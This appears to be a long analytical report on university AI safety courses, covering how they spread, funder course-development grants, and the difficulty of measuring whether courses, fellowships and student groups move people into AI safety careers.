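A former teaching assistant could bring another university much more than a reading list, because marking the homework shows them which assignments confuse students and how long each one takes. The assistants on the first Harvard course are obvious candidates to do this, but the course ended only in December 2025, so they have had little time to find teaching jobs elsewhere.

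Jaime Fernández Fisac, the Berkeley doctoral student who later joined the Princeton faculty, nearly followed this route. In March 2025 he gave a guest talk in Henderson's week on monitoring and control, and the suggested readings included a paper he co-wrote on safety filters for autonomous systems. Princeton students learned from someone who had taken a Berkeley safety course, but there is no sign that he brought the course to Princeton.

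Daniel Brown also came from Berkeley, where he finished a postdoctoral position in 2022, according to the University of Utah's *People*. A University of Utah syllabus shows that he was teaching Human-AI Alignment that autumn, which makes the 2023 class its second run. He had started the course before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he can't have been responding to it. Berkeley had offered three related courses by then, but Brown doesn't credit any of them in his public schedule. He clearly brought an interest in the subject to Utah, but he may not have based his course on a Berkeley syllabus.

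### Students who find a sponsor

Students at Berkeley could turn a reading group into a DeCal, a student-led course. They would already have a curriculum, and their faculty sponsor wouldn't have to be an expert in AI safety. This could be the easiest way to start a class at a university with no specialist, although the faculty might not notice if the student teachers got something wrong.

None of the AI safety courses discussed so far is known to have begun this way. Hazan's *AI Safety & Alignment* page lists a student group, Princeton AI Alignment, among its resources, but that doesn't show the group asked for the seminar or helped to plan it. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that students don't use this route, because the classes students run are small and their websites often disappear when the organisers graduate.

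### Paying professors to develop courses

Funding for courses is better documented. From at least 2021, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid academics to develop courses related to its work on catastrophic risks. Eligible topics included technical AI alignment, the long-run effects of AI, biosecurity, effective altruism and longtermism, which is roughly the view that people should give significant weight to the long-term consequences of their actions.

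An Open Philanthropy grant could cover summer salary, graduate assistants, up to $10,000 for guest speakers, and a teaching buyout, which frees a professor from another course. Mid-career academics who needed salary or a buyout could expect about $30,000 to $50,000. Applicants submitted an outline of about a page, a short reading list, a budget and an enrolment estimate. Open Philanthropy preferred courses likely to attract many students but would consider small graduate seminars. It also accepted proposals to turn an existing course into a free online one.

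After teaching the course, grantees had to send in the syllabus, enrolment statistics, student evaluations and about half a page on how it went. They also had to send the final exam or paper if their university allowed it. Open Philanthropy hoped they would teach the course at least three times and encouraged them to put the syllabus online, but required neither.

Coefficient Giving lists 17 past grantees, some of them teams. Five developed courses on AI, and eight developed courses on longtermism or effective altruism. The AI courses include one on mechanistic interpretability by Mike X Cohen and one on law, ethics and alignment by Federico Faroldi. Three more were at American universities:

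| University and course | Grant | Awarded | Classes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, Philosophy of AI | $15,524 | July 2022 | Autumn 2022, spring 2023 |
| Utah, Human-AI Alignment | $31,773 | August 2023 | Autumn 2022, autumn 2023 |
| Illinois, Computation and Humanity's Future | $58,141 | – | – |

The Utah grant can't have started the course. Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment* dates the award to August 2023, the month Brown's second class began. The money may still have helped him improve the course or persuade his department to let him repeat it. There is no record of a third class.

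Open Philanthropy's *University of Washington — Philosophy of AI Course Development* records a grant to Jared Moore, awarded before he first taught the course. He taught it twice in the following academic year and left his post as a lecturer in summer 2023, according to Sentientism's *Jared Moore*. He is now a doctoral student at Stanford, where he taught a different course with David Gottlieb in spring 2026. In *How to make a moral agent*, Moore and Gottlieb (2026) ask whether people can hold advanced AI systems responsible for what they do or rely on them to make ethical decisions. If nobody at Washington took over the philosophy course, the grant paid for it to be taught twice there and perhaps for some of Moore's preparation for his later teaching.

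Open Philanthropy confirms that it gave the University of Illinois $58,141 for the philosopher Ben Levinstein to develop a course on alignment and other topics in computer science and philosophy. His syllabus is public, but it is unclear whether the course is still taught.

Other grants were of a similar size. The largest on record is $85,000 for two courses at MIT, one a seminar for science journalists, according to Open Philanthropy's *Michael Specter — Course Development Support*. Berkeley received $53,983 for a course on forecasting, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Course Development Support (Jacob Steinhardt)*. Good Ventures also lists $50,300 for an ethics course and related textbook at Michigan. Edinburgh received $47,000 for a course on psychology and the world's most pressing problems, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Edinburgh — Effective Altruism Psychology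 Course*. Open Philanthropy gave $33,000 for a course on longtermism at the University of Southern California. Princeton received $27,555 for an undergraduate seminar, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — Existential Risk Course Development*.

These nine grants total $402,276, an average of about $44,700. If the other eight were about the same size, the whole list would total around $760,000. Open Philanthropy gave almost as much, $730,000 over three years, for one researcher's work on robustness at the University of Washington.

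The programme was still accepting applications in September 2025. Coefficient Giving has since closed it "for the foreseeable future" without giving a reason on the programme's page. The page also has no enrolment figures or evaluations, though grantees had to report both. Those figures would be unusually useful because few AI safety courses publish their enrolment.

Professors may still be able to get money for a course. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* is an open call that covers online and in-person courses, fellowships and bootcamps. But its examples of past training grants are BlueDot, ML4Good and MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley, none of which is a university. The call doesn't mention summer salary or teaching buyouts, so a professor would have to ask whether the funder would cover them.

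### An offer to help universities copy Harvard's seminar

After Harvard's first class ended, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving invited faculty and graduate students at other research universities to run their own versions. They could fill in an interest form, and the funder might help with administrative costs. The head teaching assistant also offered to help and said some conversations with people elsewhere had already begun.

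By October 2026, no university appears to have announced a course that resulted from the grantmaker's offer. That isn't surprising, since a professor who replied early in the year would still have needed a timetable slot and people to help teach. Liokumovich's course is the closest candidate because its web page links to Barak's materials, but nothing connects it to the offer.

Anyone who copies the seminar will start with a syllabus, lecture videos, an entry assignment, a long list of project ideas and the first students' papers. They won't have Barak's contacts, but the head teaching assistant thought a very similar course could be valuable without famous guest speakers if it had a good professor and staff willing to put in a lot of time.

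The assistant was less confident that the format would suit undergraduates. The Harvard course gave little weight to grades, and some assignments went out before the grading rubrics were ready. Most of the students were graduate-level and could work out what the staff wanted. An instructor with a less experienced class would need to write clearer instructions and check more often that students had done the reading, which would use up some of the time saved by borrowing the course.

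### Finding someone to teach it

Administrative help is of little use to a department with nobody to teach the course. Before ChatGPT came out, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, studied whether the United States had too few AI teachers. It found that computer science enrolments had grown much faster than faculty numbers over the previous decade, and that universities had begun restricting access to courses. The researchers thought the evidence pointed to a shortage but couldn't be certain, because it is hard to measure how many instructors a university needs.

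CSET found little evidence that technology companies, which are often blamed for hiring professors and new PhDs, had distorted the academic job market. A growing share of PhD graduates was going into industry, but roughly the same number entered academia each year. For example, if 30 of 100 graduates become academics one year and 30 of 150 do so later, the share falls from 30% to 20% even though universities hire the same number. CSET concluded that universities could close the gap by creating more faculty positions, though they might not be able to afford them.

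That conclusion may not hold as well for AI safety. Far fewer people know the subject well enough to teach it, and many of them work at AI companies, as most of Harvard's outside speakers did. A large department that loses one of its ten machine learning professors can ask the others to cover the courses that professor taught, but if it loses its only safety researcher, it may have to cancel the safety seminar. Higher salaries in industry could therefore harm safety teaching more than AI teaching as a whole, even if CSET was right about the country overall.

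A department's other teaching needs are probably a more common obstacle. Muzny and colleagues found that American universities are adding AI majors quickly. A department has to staff those majors' required courses before it can offer an optional seminar. A teaching buyout pays to release a professor from, say, introductory machine learning, but the department still has to find someone else to teach hundreds of students. If replacements are scarce, the head of department may sensibly turn the money down.

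Approval procedures rarely delay a trial seminar offered under a special-topics number, but they can slow a department that wants to make the course permanent or require it for a degree.

Creating more faculty positions would help only if departments hired people who wanted to teach AI safety. One reader of the Harvard assistant's account argued that the people most worried about AI risk seldom get the chance to teach, because of how computer science departments hire. If so, more hiring could produce many new AI courses but very few on safety.

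### Why a syllabus may not be enough

Research on university teaching suggests that the choice of instructor matters a great deal. Biasi and Ma (2021), in *The Education-Innovation Gap*, compared the text of 1.7 million syllabi with 20 million academic articles. They measured how far each course was from recent research:

education-innovation gap = similarity to articles from 15 years earlier ÷ similarity to articles from one to three years earlier

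A higher gap means that a syllabus has more in common with older work relative to newer work. For example, a syllabus that scores 0.3 for similarity to the older articles and 0.2 for the newer ones has a gap of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. A syllabus with those scores reversed is closer to recent research and has a gap of about 0.67.

In that 2021 draft, instructors accounted for 40% to 50% of the variation in the gap. In a 2023 revision, Biasi and Ma reported that courses still differed greatly after they controlled for field, level and year, and that instructors active in research taught more recent knowledge. So two departments that start with the same public syllabus could be teaching quite different courses after a few years. A department with an active safety researcher would probably replace outdated readings sooner.

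This finding doesn't show which departments will start a safety course, because the measure only compares existing courses. Almost any AI safety syllabus would also look up to date, since so much of the literature is recent. Most of the readings Henderson suggested in 2025 were less than five years old. But the finding fits what has happened so far, as Russell, Hazan, Grosse, Barak, Niekum and Brown all do AI research.

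Teaching newer research may also benefit students. In a later paper, *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success*, Biasi and Ma linked 459,415 syllabi from seven public universities in Texas to student records. They studied changes instructors made to syllabi after students had enrolled, so the students could not have chosen the course for its new content. They found that exposure to newer research made students more likely to finish their degrees and attend graduate school, and raised their earnings. A department could cite this when deciding whether to free a researcher to teach a new seminar, though the study covers university teaching in general and doesn't show that a safety course leads students into safety work.

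### Whether one funder shapes what students learn

Open Philanthropy chose the topics for its course grants, and some of them, such as longtermism and effective altruism, reflect its own outlook. It also paid for research by some of the same professors. It gave $140,000 to Brown's project at Utah, more than four times his course grant, and $80,000 for Levinstein's alignment research at Illinois. A professor who hopes for more research money has a reason to avoid offending the funder, even if nobody there comments on the syllabus.

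Open Philanthropy's influence also went beyond the courses it paid for. In September 2025, it listed seven courses that it hadn't funded but would have been excited to fund. The instructors of four of these courses led organisations or labs that it supported, including Russell's centre at Berkeley. It has also funded BlueDot, so a student could encounter its priorities first in a reading group and then in a university course.

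Open Philanthropy did, however, invite applicants to take original approaches, "including critical" ones, and didn't hold them to the details of their outlines. Such an invitation is easy to write, so what grantees taught is better evidence of their freedom. The funder particularly wanted alignment courses to discuss existential risk, yet Brown gave that subject only one session at Utah in 2023.

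The first required reading in the University of Washington's *Philosophy of AI* was from a book by Melanie Mitchell, who later took the sceptical side in a public debate about AI risk. This suggests that Moore was free to choose an author who disagreed with the funder. The chapters were about the history of AI, though, so they don't show that he taught the case against worrying about existential risk.

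Brown's schedule is less reassuring on this point, because the only reading for his session on existential risk was an overview of catastrophic risks, with no reply from a critic. Hazan, who isn't on the list of grantees, included a group of critical readings in his seminar that term. Two courses are too few for a fair comparison, and Brown may have presented the objections in class.

These grants are probably too small to control how universities teach AI safety. Of the 11 clear examples of AI safety courses identified earlier, only Utah's is on Open Philanthropy's list, and Brown had already taught it once without the grant. Open Philanthropy could have had much more influence over which courses on longtermism existed, because few other funders are likely to pay for them.

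It could also have had that influence without changing any syllabus. Academics who think longtermism is a mistake may not apply to a funder that takes it seriously, even if the funder invites critics to apply. Coefficient Giving links to syllabi for 12 of the 17 grantees, so an outside researcher could compare them with unfunded courses on the same subjects and count how many readings argue against the funder's views. If the funder also released the applications it rejected, with names removed, the researcher could see whether critics had applied and how often they had won grants.

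## What students do after a course

When Open Philanthropy paid professors, it asked them for enrolment figures and student evaluations, but not for information on what their students did afterwards. Universities don't seem to have asked either. No credit-bearing AI safety course appears to have published its students' career outcomes, so the share of these students who go on to work in AI safety is unknown.

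Nobody has followed up a whole class, partly because universities usually survey their graduates by degree rather than by class, and partly because most of the courses are very new. A doctoral student who took Hazan's Princeton seminar in her first year, in autumn 2023, may still be writing her thesis. The only evidence so far is individual stories, such as that of Jaime Fernández Fisac, who attended Berkeley's 2016 course and became a Princeton professor. Nobody has counted how many of his classmates did something else.

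Charities, student groups and research fellowships have published more. But they often mix up four outcomes: a plan to work on AI safety, a place on another training programme, a published paper and a paid job in the field. A student might say she wants a safety career, spend the summer on a research fellowship, post her results online and then take a job in advertising. She would count as a success on the first three outcomes but not the fourth.

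BlueDot Impact ran a bootcamp for people who might handle operations at AI safety organisations. In *First ops bootcamp lessons*, its staff report that nine participants said they would apply for safety jobs. The staff were pleased with that, but said the main tests would be how many participants got jobs at the UK government's AI Security Institute and whether graduates were working in AI safety about three months later.

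### ML Safety Scholars, summer 2022

The Center for AI Safety ran ML Safety Scholars online in 2022, mostly for undergraduates. Woodside, who managed it, later wrote an account of what went well and badly. The programme began with two weeks of machine learning and three of deep learning. Students then took Hendrycks's Introduction to ML Safety, planned for three weeks, and could finish with a project. They also wrote code, summarised research papers and took an exam. Together, the teaching assistants held 16 office hours a week.

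The Center for AI Safety paid students a stipend of $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the project, and expected 30 to 40 hours of work a week. Of the graduates, 47% reported spending more than 30 hours a week, which comes to at least 300 hours over the ten-week programme, nearly three times what a typical student put into Harvard's course. The deep learning assignments were so hard that, by Woodside's estimate, students spent only about two weeks on the safety course, though they also had weekly readings on broader questions, such as whether AI systems might seek power.

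More than 450 people applied and just over 100 got in. Of those, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The most common reasons for leaving were personal, family or health problems (13 people) and wanting to spend the time on something else (12). Many students had assumed the stated hours were exaggerated. Another eight left after plagiarising, and Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism in all. He thought the stipend had probably made cheating more tempting, but most graduates said they couldn't have taken part without it.

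Every graduate answered an anonymous survey at the end, because Woodside made it a condition of the final payment. Of the 63 graduates, 44 (70%) said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. If none of the dropouts changed their minds, about 42% of the people admitted came to see the problem as more important.

Woodside concluded that many graduates were trying to work in AI safety and that the programme had made them more confident in that choice. It had put some students off safety research. He didn't count this as a failure, since many had joined to find out whether the work suited them and might contribute in another way.

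Few of the graduates were newcomers. Before the programme, 66% had read a book on AI safety, 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group, and 90% had had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety. Students who choose a class because it fits their timetable can't be expected to give the same answers.

Woodside planned to survey the graduates again the following spring, and called that "the real test" of the programme. His account predates that survey, so it covers only what the graduates intended to do. The spring survey would still have been too early to show what jobs many of them took, because half were in their first or second year of university in autumn 2022. The Americans in that half would mostly have finished their degrees in 2025 or 2026. But Woodside published a list of the graduates and their projects, so an outside researcher could look up what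 they are doing now.

### BlueDot's class of 2022, two years later

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* covers the 342 people, out of about 450 applicants, who were offered a place on that year's alignment course. Staff looked them up on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and sent alumni a survey in January 2024. They judged that 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when they were accepted and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time about two years later. BlueDot gives the second figure as 37%, though 123 of 342 is 36%.

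BlueDot's follow-up is the most informative of any AI safety course so far, because it includes people who didn't answer the survey. However, BlueDot doesn't give the survey's response rate, and staff had to judge from a profile whether someone's work was motivated by safety. Such judgments are easier to make about people who write about AI safety online than about those who work on it without writing about it, or who stopped without saying so. The figure also combines permanent jobs with fellowships, doctoral study and independent research.

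It isn't clear how much of the course the 123 people took. In 2022, BlueDot had no reliable record of who attended or did the readings, so it counted everyone it had offered a place as a graduate. Some of them may have left after a week.

Subtracting the 18 who already worked in the field leaves 105 newcomers, or 31% of the class. There were more newcomers if some of the 18 had since left the field. When they applied, 85 of the 105 told BlueDot that they wanted to work on AI safety. The other 20 had expressed no interest in a safety career, because they planned a different one or had no plans.

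Those 20 people matter most to a university lecturer, whose class may contain many students without a plan. But BlueDot doesn't say how many of the 342 started without one. The conversion rate would be 20% if 100 did, and 10% if 200 did. BlueDot could quickly find the number from its application forms.

BlueDot Impact now tells prospective students that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". This figure can't be compared with the 2022 result, because it covers a shorter period and the courses now include biosecurity. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, criticised BlueDot for publishing the figure without a definition of an impactful role, a denominator or a method.

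Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, checked 17 programmes that train people for AI safety work, none of them a university course. Only two published a response rate for the survey behind their results. LASR Labs, which runs a research fellowship, says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but Thomas-Walters found the claim only in recruitment posts. Her audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment, including a response rate, that it had previously used only in a funding application.

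### Student groups

The AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech, a student group, had an unusually good year in 2025–26. More than 15 of its members won paid fellowships or full-time jobs, according to *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (2026). That year it accepted about 170 people into its introductory reading groups, which it also calls fellowships. Dividing 15 by 170 would give a conversion rate of 9%.

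That rate would be meaningless, because the 15 were members of the group and hadn't necessarily taken the introductory programme that year. The organisers describe three major successes in detail without mentioning a reading group in any of them. One person became an organiser after a dinner, took a research fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR. Another got involved after organisers met him to hear about his research, and the third through a friendship and a conversation over pizza. The organisers still rate the reading groups as their most valuable activity, because they find talented people there. Almost everyone in the group who is likely to stay in the field had shown an interest in AI safety early on.

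The Georgia Tech organisers were less successful with people who had finished the reading groups and wanted to do research. They asked some to study the projects offered by SPAR, a remote mentoring programme, and spend a week or two developing an idea of their own. The organisers would then help them approach a mentor. None pursued a project afterwards. Most weren't yet strong enough for the leading fellowships, and few Georgia Tech professors work on AI safety.

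Georgia Tech also ran cohorts in which people worked through a demanding technical curriculum with little supervision. Of about 40 participants, only two still work with the group, and the organisers have closed the scheme. This low figure measures only whether participants stayed with the group, so someone who had moved to London for a safety job would count as a loss.

Other student groups mostly report participation. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, which covers the previous year at Georgia Tech, reports that about half the people who submitted work to the group's hackathon track then joined the introductory programme or became engaged members. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that a weekly paper-reading group of about 15 students grew into two large organisations within three months, though the one at MIT struggled to keep people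 coming. Both are evidence that students will get involved, but organisers would have to wait years to learn what those students go on to do.

### Fellowships, papers and jobs

A research fellowship is a common next step after a course. Fellows usually work full-time for a few months under an experienced researcher, often with a stipend, so organisers tend to count a fellowship as a placement. The best-known fellowships are hard to get into. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 round of MATS, which made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants.

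A fellowship doesn't guarantee a job, and there may soon be more fellows than jobs for them. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. The whole field employs only a few thousand people, so unless it grows very quickly, many of those fellows will have to take another fellowship or work on something else.

MATS has followed up with its fellows several times. In early to mid 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 of them (46%) replied. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of respondents were employed or interning in alignment work or doing alignment research independently. The share of all alumni doing such work would be about 36% if none of the people who didn't reply were doing it, and 90% if all of them were.

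What counts as safety work is unclear even in a survey this specific. Three alumni of the full programme said they worked on AI capabilities, though someone sorting them by employer might put all three in AI safety. Two were at Anthropic, one on the pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of a model's training, and the other on both "alignment and pretraining", as utilistrutil records. The third worked at an incubator on start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

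For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected the profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, then used AI tools and his own judgement to decide which of them worked in AI safety. He could include only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and he calls the results directional.

Papers are easier to define than safety work, but organisers count them generously. Five months after a 2024 round of MATS, 75% of the 36 fellows who had stayed for an extra research period had published something, counting forum posts and code, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. Conferences had accepted 57% of this work. If each fellow who published had one piece, roughly 43% of the 36 had work accepted.

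The date of the survey can change the result as much as the definition. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. Of the 43 respondents from the oldest rounds in the analysis, 79% had published since the programme. Of the 33 from the two newest, 36% had. Papers take time to write and review, so an organiser who surveyed only the newest group would conclude that the programme was less than half as productive. (The analysis is less useful on jobs, because its text and its table disagree about how many alumni worked at safety organisations.)

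| Programme | People followed | Response rate | Delay | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars, 2022 | 63 graduates | 100% | None | Thinking AI safety more important | 70% |
| BlueDot alignment course, 2022 | 342 people offered places | Not given; staff also searched online | About 2 years | Roughly full-time AI safety work | 36% |
| BlueDot's current claim | Not given | Not given | Up to 6 months | "Impactful roles" | 25% |
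| Georgia Tech group, 2025–26 | Members, total unclear | No survey | Up to a year | Paid fellowship or full-time job | More than 15 people |
| MATS, first four rounds | 72 of about 157 alumni | 46% | Under 1 year to about 2 years | Alignment job, internship or independent research | 78% of respondents |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 36 fellows | Not given | 5 months | Full-time AI safety work | 61% |

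The MATS results are higher than BlueDot's partly because MATS is more selective. BlueDot offered places to about three-quarters of its applicants in 2022, while MATS now accepts about 5%. A university course that admits anyone with the prerequisites would probably have a lower rate than either.

### What working researchers say influenced them

Another approach is to ask people already in the field how they got there, as Open Philanthropy did in 2020 and 2023. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives results from the second survey, in which 329 people each listed the four most important influences on their careers. They could name anything, including a partner or their own curiosity.

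The most common answer was a university group, named by 82 people (25%). Another 66 (20%) named the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and 37 (11%) named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first people to warn about AI risk. Only five (2%) named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, and six named MATS.

The online course probably reached more than five of these people. Someone who took it and later attended a research fellowship that changed their life might leave the course off a list of four. Many student groups also ran the same curriculum themselves. Asya tells the story of Adam, who joined the Harvard group's AI Safety Fundamentals reading group, made most of his close friends there, met a senior researcher at one of its retreats and went through MATS to a job at Redwood Research. If he had answered the survey, he might have written "university group" instead of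 naming the course.

The survey also didn't sample AI safety researchers at random. Open Philanthropy wanted to evaluate its own grants, and the survey included people who worked on other global catastrophic risks and promising people early in their careers. Asya is on the team that makes those grants. By 2023, there had also been very few credit-bearing courses for respondents to name.

Asya also asked eight people she thinks are doing valuable work how they came to it. Two of them, Adam and the MATS co-leader Ryan Kidd, took AI Safety Fundamentals. None mentions a university course on AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, got started when someone handed him a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He took degrees in cognitive science and computer science and then a master's in machine learning to prepare for safety work. Most of the eight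 say someone invited them to a workshop, offered them work or told them to apply for something.

MATS alumni gave similar accounts of what helped them later. In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CVs, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that a mentor had given them a reference. A professor can provide all of these, but with a class of 65, teaching skills is much easier than writing well-informed references.

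### Two percentages that are easy to confuse

Even if a survey found that 40% of AI safety researchers had once taken an AI safety course, a new student's chance of becoming a researcher could be far lower than 40%.

Imagine a field with 1,000 researchers, and courses that have taught 5,000 people. Of these, 400 belong to both groups. So 40% of researchers took a course (400 of 1,000), but only 8% of the people who took a course became researchers (400 of 5,000). The two percentages are related as follows:

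conversion = share of researchers who took a course × (number of researchers ÷ number of people who took a course)

Here that is 40% × (1,000 ÷ 5,000), or 8%. Either percentage can change while the other stays the same:

| | Researchers | Took a course | Both | Share of researchers who took a course | Share of course-takers who became researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 5,000 | 400 | 40% | 8% |
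| Courses teach 5,000 more people, and none becomes a researcher | 1,000 | 10,000 | 400 | 40% | 4% |
| The field hires 1,000 more people who never took a course | 2,000 | 5,000 | 400 | 20% | 8% |

In the second row, the courses have become half as effective per student, but a survey of researchers would not show the change. In the third row, the same survey would make the courses appear less important than before, although students were just as likely to become researchers.

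The 123 people BlueDot counted in early 2024 were 36% of its 2022 class. In an interview published by BlueDot Impact, its head, Dewi Erwan, estimates that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. The 123 would be about 4% to 6% of a field that size, though their share was probably higher in early 2024, when the field was smaller.

BlueDot's current 25% figure for "impactful roles" can't mean that a quarter of all its alumni found full-time AI safety jobs. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, so a quarter would be at least 2,500 people. That is about as many as Erwan thinks work in the entire field, and many researchers never took a BlueDot course. Either the "impactful roles" include many jobs outside AI safety, or the 25% applies only to some of the graduates.

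### Students who do something else

Most people who take an AI safety course will never work in the field, so they add nothing to the course's conversion rate, but some will still use what they learned. A software engineer who builds a medical chatbot might insist that, before release, her team test whether it recommends dangerous doses. She could prevent more harm that week than a classmate who is still applying for fellowships.

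Government officials may be an especially useful audience, since a few of them can influence rules that apply to every developer. BlueDot Impact has provided British policymakers with training materials on AI safety. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, relaunched a course on US AI policy in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Alumni of GovAI's programmes went to the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute that year, but the report doesn't show whether any of them had taken the course. Members of the Georgia Tech group found places at the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Whether these are AI safety jobs depends on the work involved.

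Researchers in other subjects can also pick up ideas from AI safety. Organisers at Georgia Tech met about eight professors who were new to the group. One of the projects that followed applied interpretability methods to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. More than six faculty members also promised verbally to contribute to a research centre for AI safety. If the university opens it, some students who now have no supervisor might find one there.

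Some former students teach others. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* describes an undergraduate at George Washington University who had planned to major in political science. The student completed BlueDot's AI governance programme, ran public workshops on AI safety during a summer internship, and then started a student group on AI policy. One ML Safety Scholar was planning a reading group at their university when the programme ended. BlueDot estimates that more than 100 local groups have used its curricula.

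The effect of alumni who go on to train more powerful models is harder to judge, because they may make the models safer or may mainly speed up their development.

Lists of graduates' employers are weak evidence of what a course achieved. BlueDot says its graduates include people at major AI companies, top universities and governments, but it made its courses part-time because it expected the most capable students to already have demanding jobs. An official who took the course in the evenings and stayed in the same post would appear on such a list even if she learned nothing.

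It would be more informative to ask former students, a year or two later, to describe one decision they made differently at work because of the course. An answer like "I am more aware of the risks" would be weak evidence. If an engineer said she had delayed a release and named the test that had failed, an outsider could check her account.

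## How much of the career effect the course itself causes

Of the 105 newcomers from BlueDot's 2022 class who were working on AI safety two years later, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to. Many of them might have entered the field without the course. Even a complete follow-up can't show how many, because it can't record what they would have done otherwise.

### How selection inflates a conversion rate

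Suppose 20 students in a class of 60 had decided on AI safety work before the first lecture, and two years later 24 of the 60 are doing it. The conversion rate is 40%, but the course's effect excludes students who would have ended up in the field anyway. If all 20 would have carried out their plans regardless, the effect is four people, or about 7% of the class, which is a sixth of the conversion rate.

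The assumption about the 20 is probably too hard on the course. Students change their plans, and one who meant to work on AI safety might drift into finance if nobody in her department shared her interest. But some of the four newcomers might have discovered the subject through a student group or a free online course. The course may also have put off people who would otherwise have entered the field. The conversion rate is 40% in every row of this table:

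| What would have happened without the course | In the field without it | Course's effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 committed students enter, and no one else does | 20 | 4 |
| All 20 enter, and 2 of the 4 newcomers find the field through a reading group | 22 | 2 |
| 3 of the 20 give up, and no one else enters | 17 | 7 |
| 3 of the 20 give up, and 2 of the 4 newcomers find a reading group | 19 | 5 |
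| All 20 enter, and so do 5 students whom the course put off | 25 | −1 |

Each course will probably have less effect on students' careers as more ways into the field open up. A student who would have had nowhere to learn about AI safety in 2018 can now choose between a seminar, a reading group and Barak's lectures on YouTube. Removing any one of these would change fewer careers, even if together they recruit more people than before.

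Incomplete records can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose 24 of a course's 60 students entered the field, a rate of 40%, but 12 students left in the third week and the instructor followed up only the 48 who finished. She would report 50% if none of the 12 entered the field, and 38% if six of them had left for research posts in AI safety. She would also miss any committed student who gave up on the subject because he found the course dull.

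Missing replies distort a comparison most when the two groups reply at different rates. Suppose ten of 100 rejected applicants now work in AI safety, compared with 40% of the class. If only 40 of the rejected applicants answer a survey, including all ten, their rate appears to be 25% instead of 10%, and the gap between the groups appears to be 15 percentage points instead of 30. This could easily happen, since rejected applicants who have moved on to other work have little reason to answer. Looking everyone up online, as BlueDot did, avoids much of the problem.

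### What controlled studies of other teaching found

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of an AI safety course's effect on careers. The closest evidence comes from other subjects, and the most relevant study is about choosing a degree.

In *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, Porter and Serra tested whether role models could persuade more women to study economics at Southern Methodist University. In spring 2016 they randomly chose four of the ten introductory economics classes. Two women with economics degrees from the university each visited those classes for 15 minutes to talk about their careers. Two female economics students had helped pick the speakers from a list of alumni, partly for their charisma.

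With only ten classes, the groups could easily have differed by chance, so Porter and Serra also used records from the same classes a year earlier:

effect = (change in the visited classes) − (change in the other classes)

In 2015, about 13% of women in each group took the next economics course within a year. In 2016, about 18% of women from the visited classes did so, compared with 11% from the others. The difference between these changes is (18 − 13) − (11 − 13), or seven points, while Porter and Serra estimate an effect of 11 points using a regression. They also estimate that the visits raised the share of women majoring in economics by eight points, from a baseline of 9%. The additional economics majors seem to have come mostly from the humanities, and women from the visited classes did as well as the others on a common exam.

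The visits had no detectable effect on men, who heard the same talks. The main result for women is less certain than it appears. In 2016, women made up 38% of the visited classes and 51% of the others. When Porter and Serra analyzed only the nine classes that had kept the same teacher and timetable, the effect on majoring was about as large but statistically weaker.

Still, the study shows that half an hour with the right people might change a big decision, which is encouraging for courses with guest speakers. Porter and Serra tentatively attribute the effect to inspiration rather than information. Women in the visited classes did learn about new careers, but none of those who named marketing or management as jobs for economists went on to major in economics.

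Changing what students go on to do is harder for an AI safety course than for introductory economics. Many students take introductory economics because the business school requires it, so few have already settled on the subject, whereas Barak's students had competed for a place. A student can also major in economics just by declaring it, but to work in AI safety she has to persuade someone to hire or fund her.

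Teaching can change everyday behaviour too. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest charitable giving. Each student had one article to read, a 50-minute discussion and an optional video. The researchers then obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students.

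Before the discussion, 52% of purchases costing at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% in the meat ethics group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The limited data showed no sign that the drop faded over the following weeks. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect and his two co-authors had predicted one, so the team had no shared expectation to bias the study.

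The assignment was only partly random, however, and all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians. When students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, 90% of those who used them bought meat or fish, whichever topic they had studied. Few used the vouchers, so this test could have missed a modest effect. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* describes the researchers' later attempt to replicate and extend the result. They gave 730 students the same article and discussion and showed half of them footage of factory farms.

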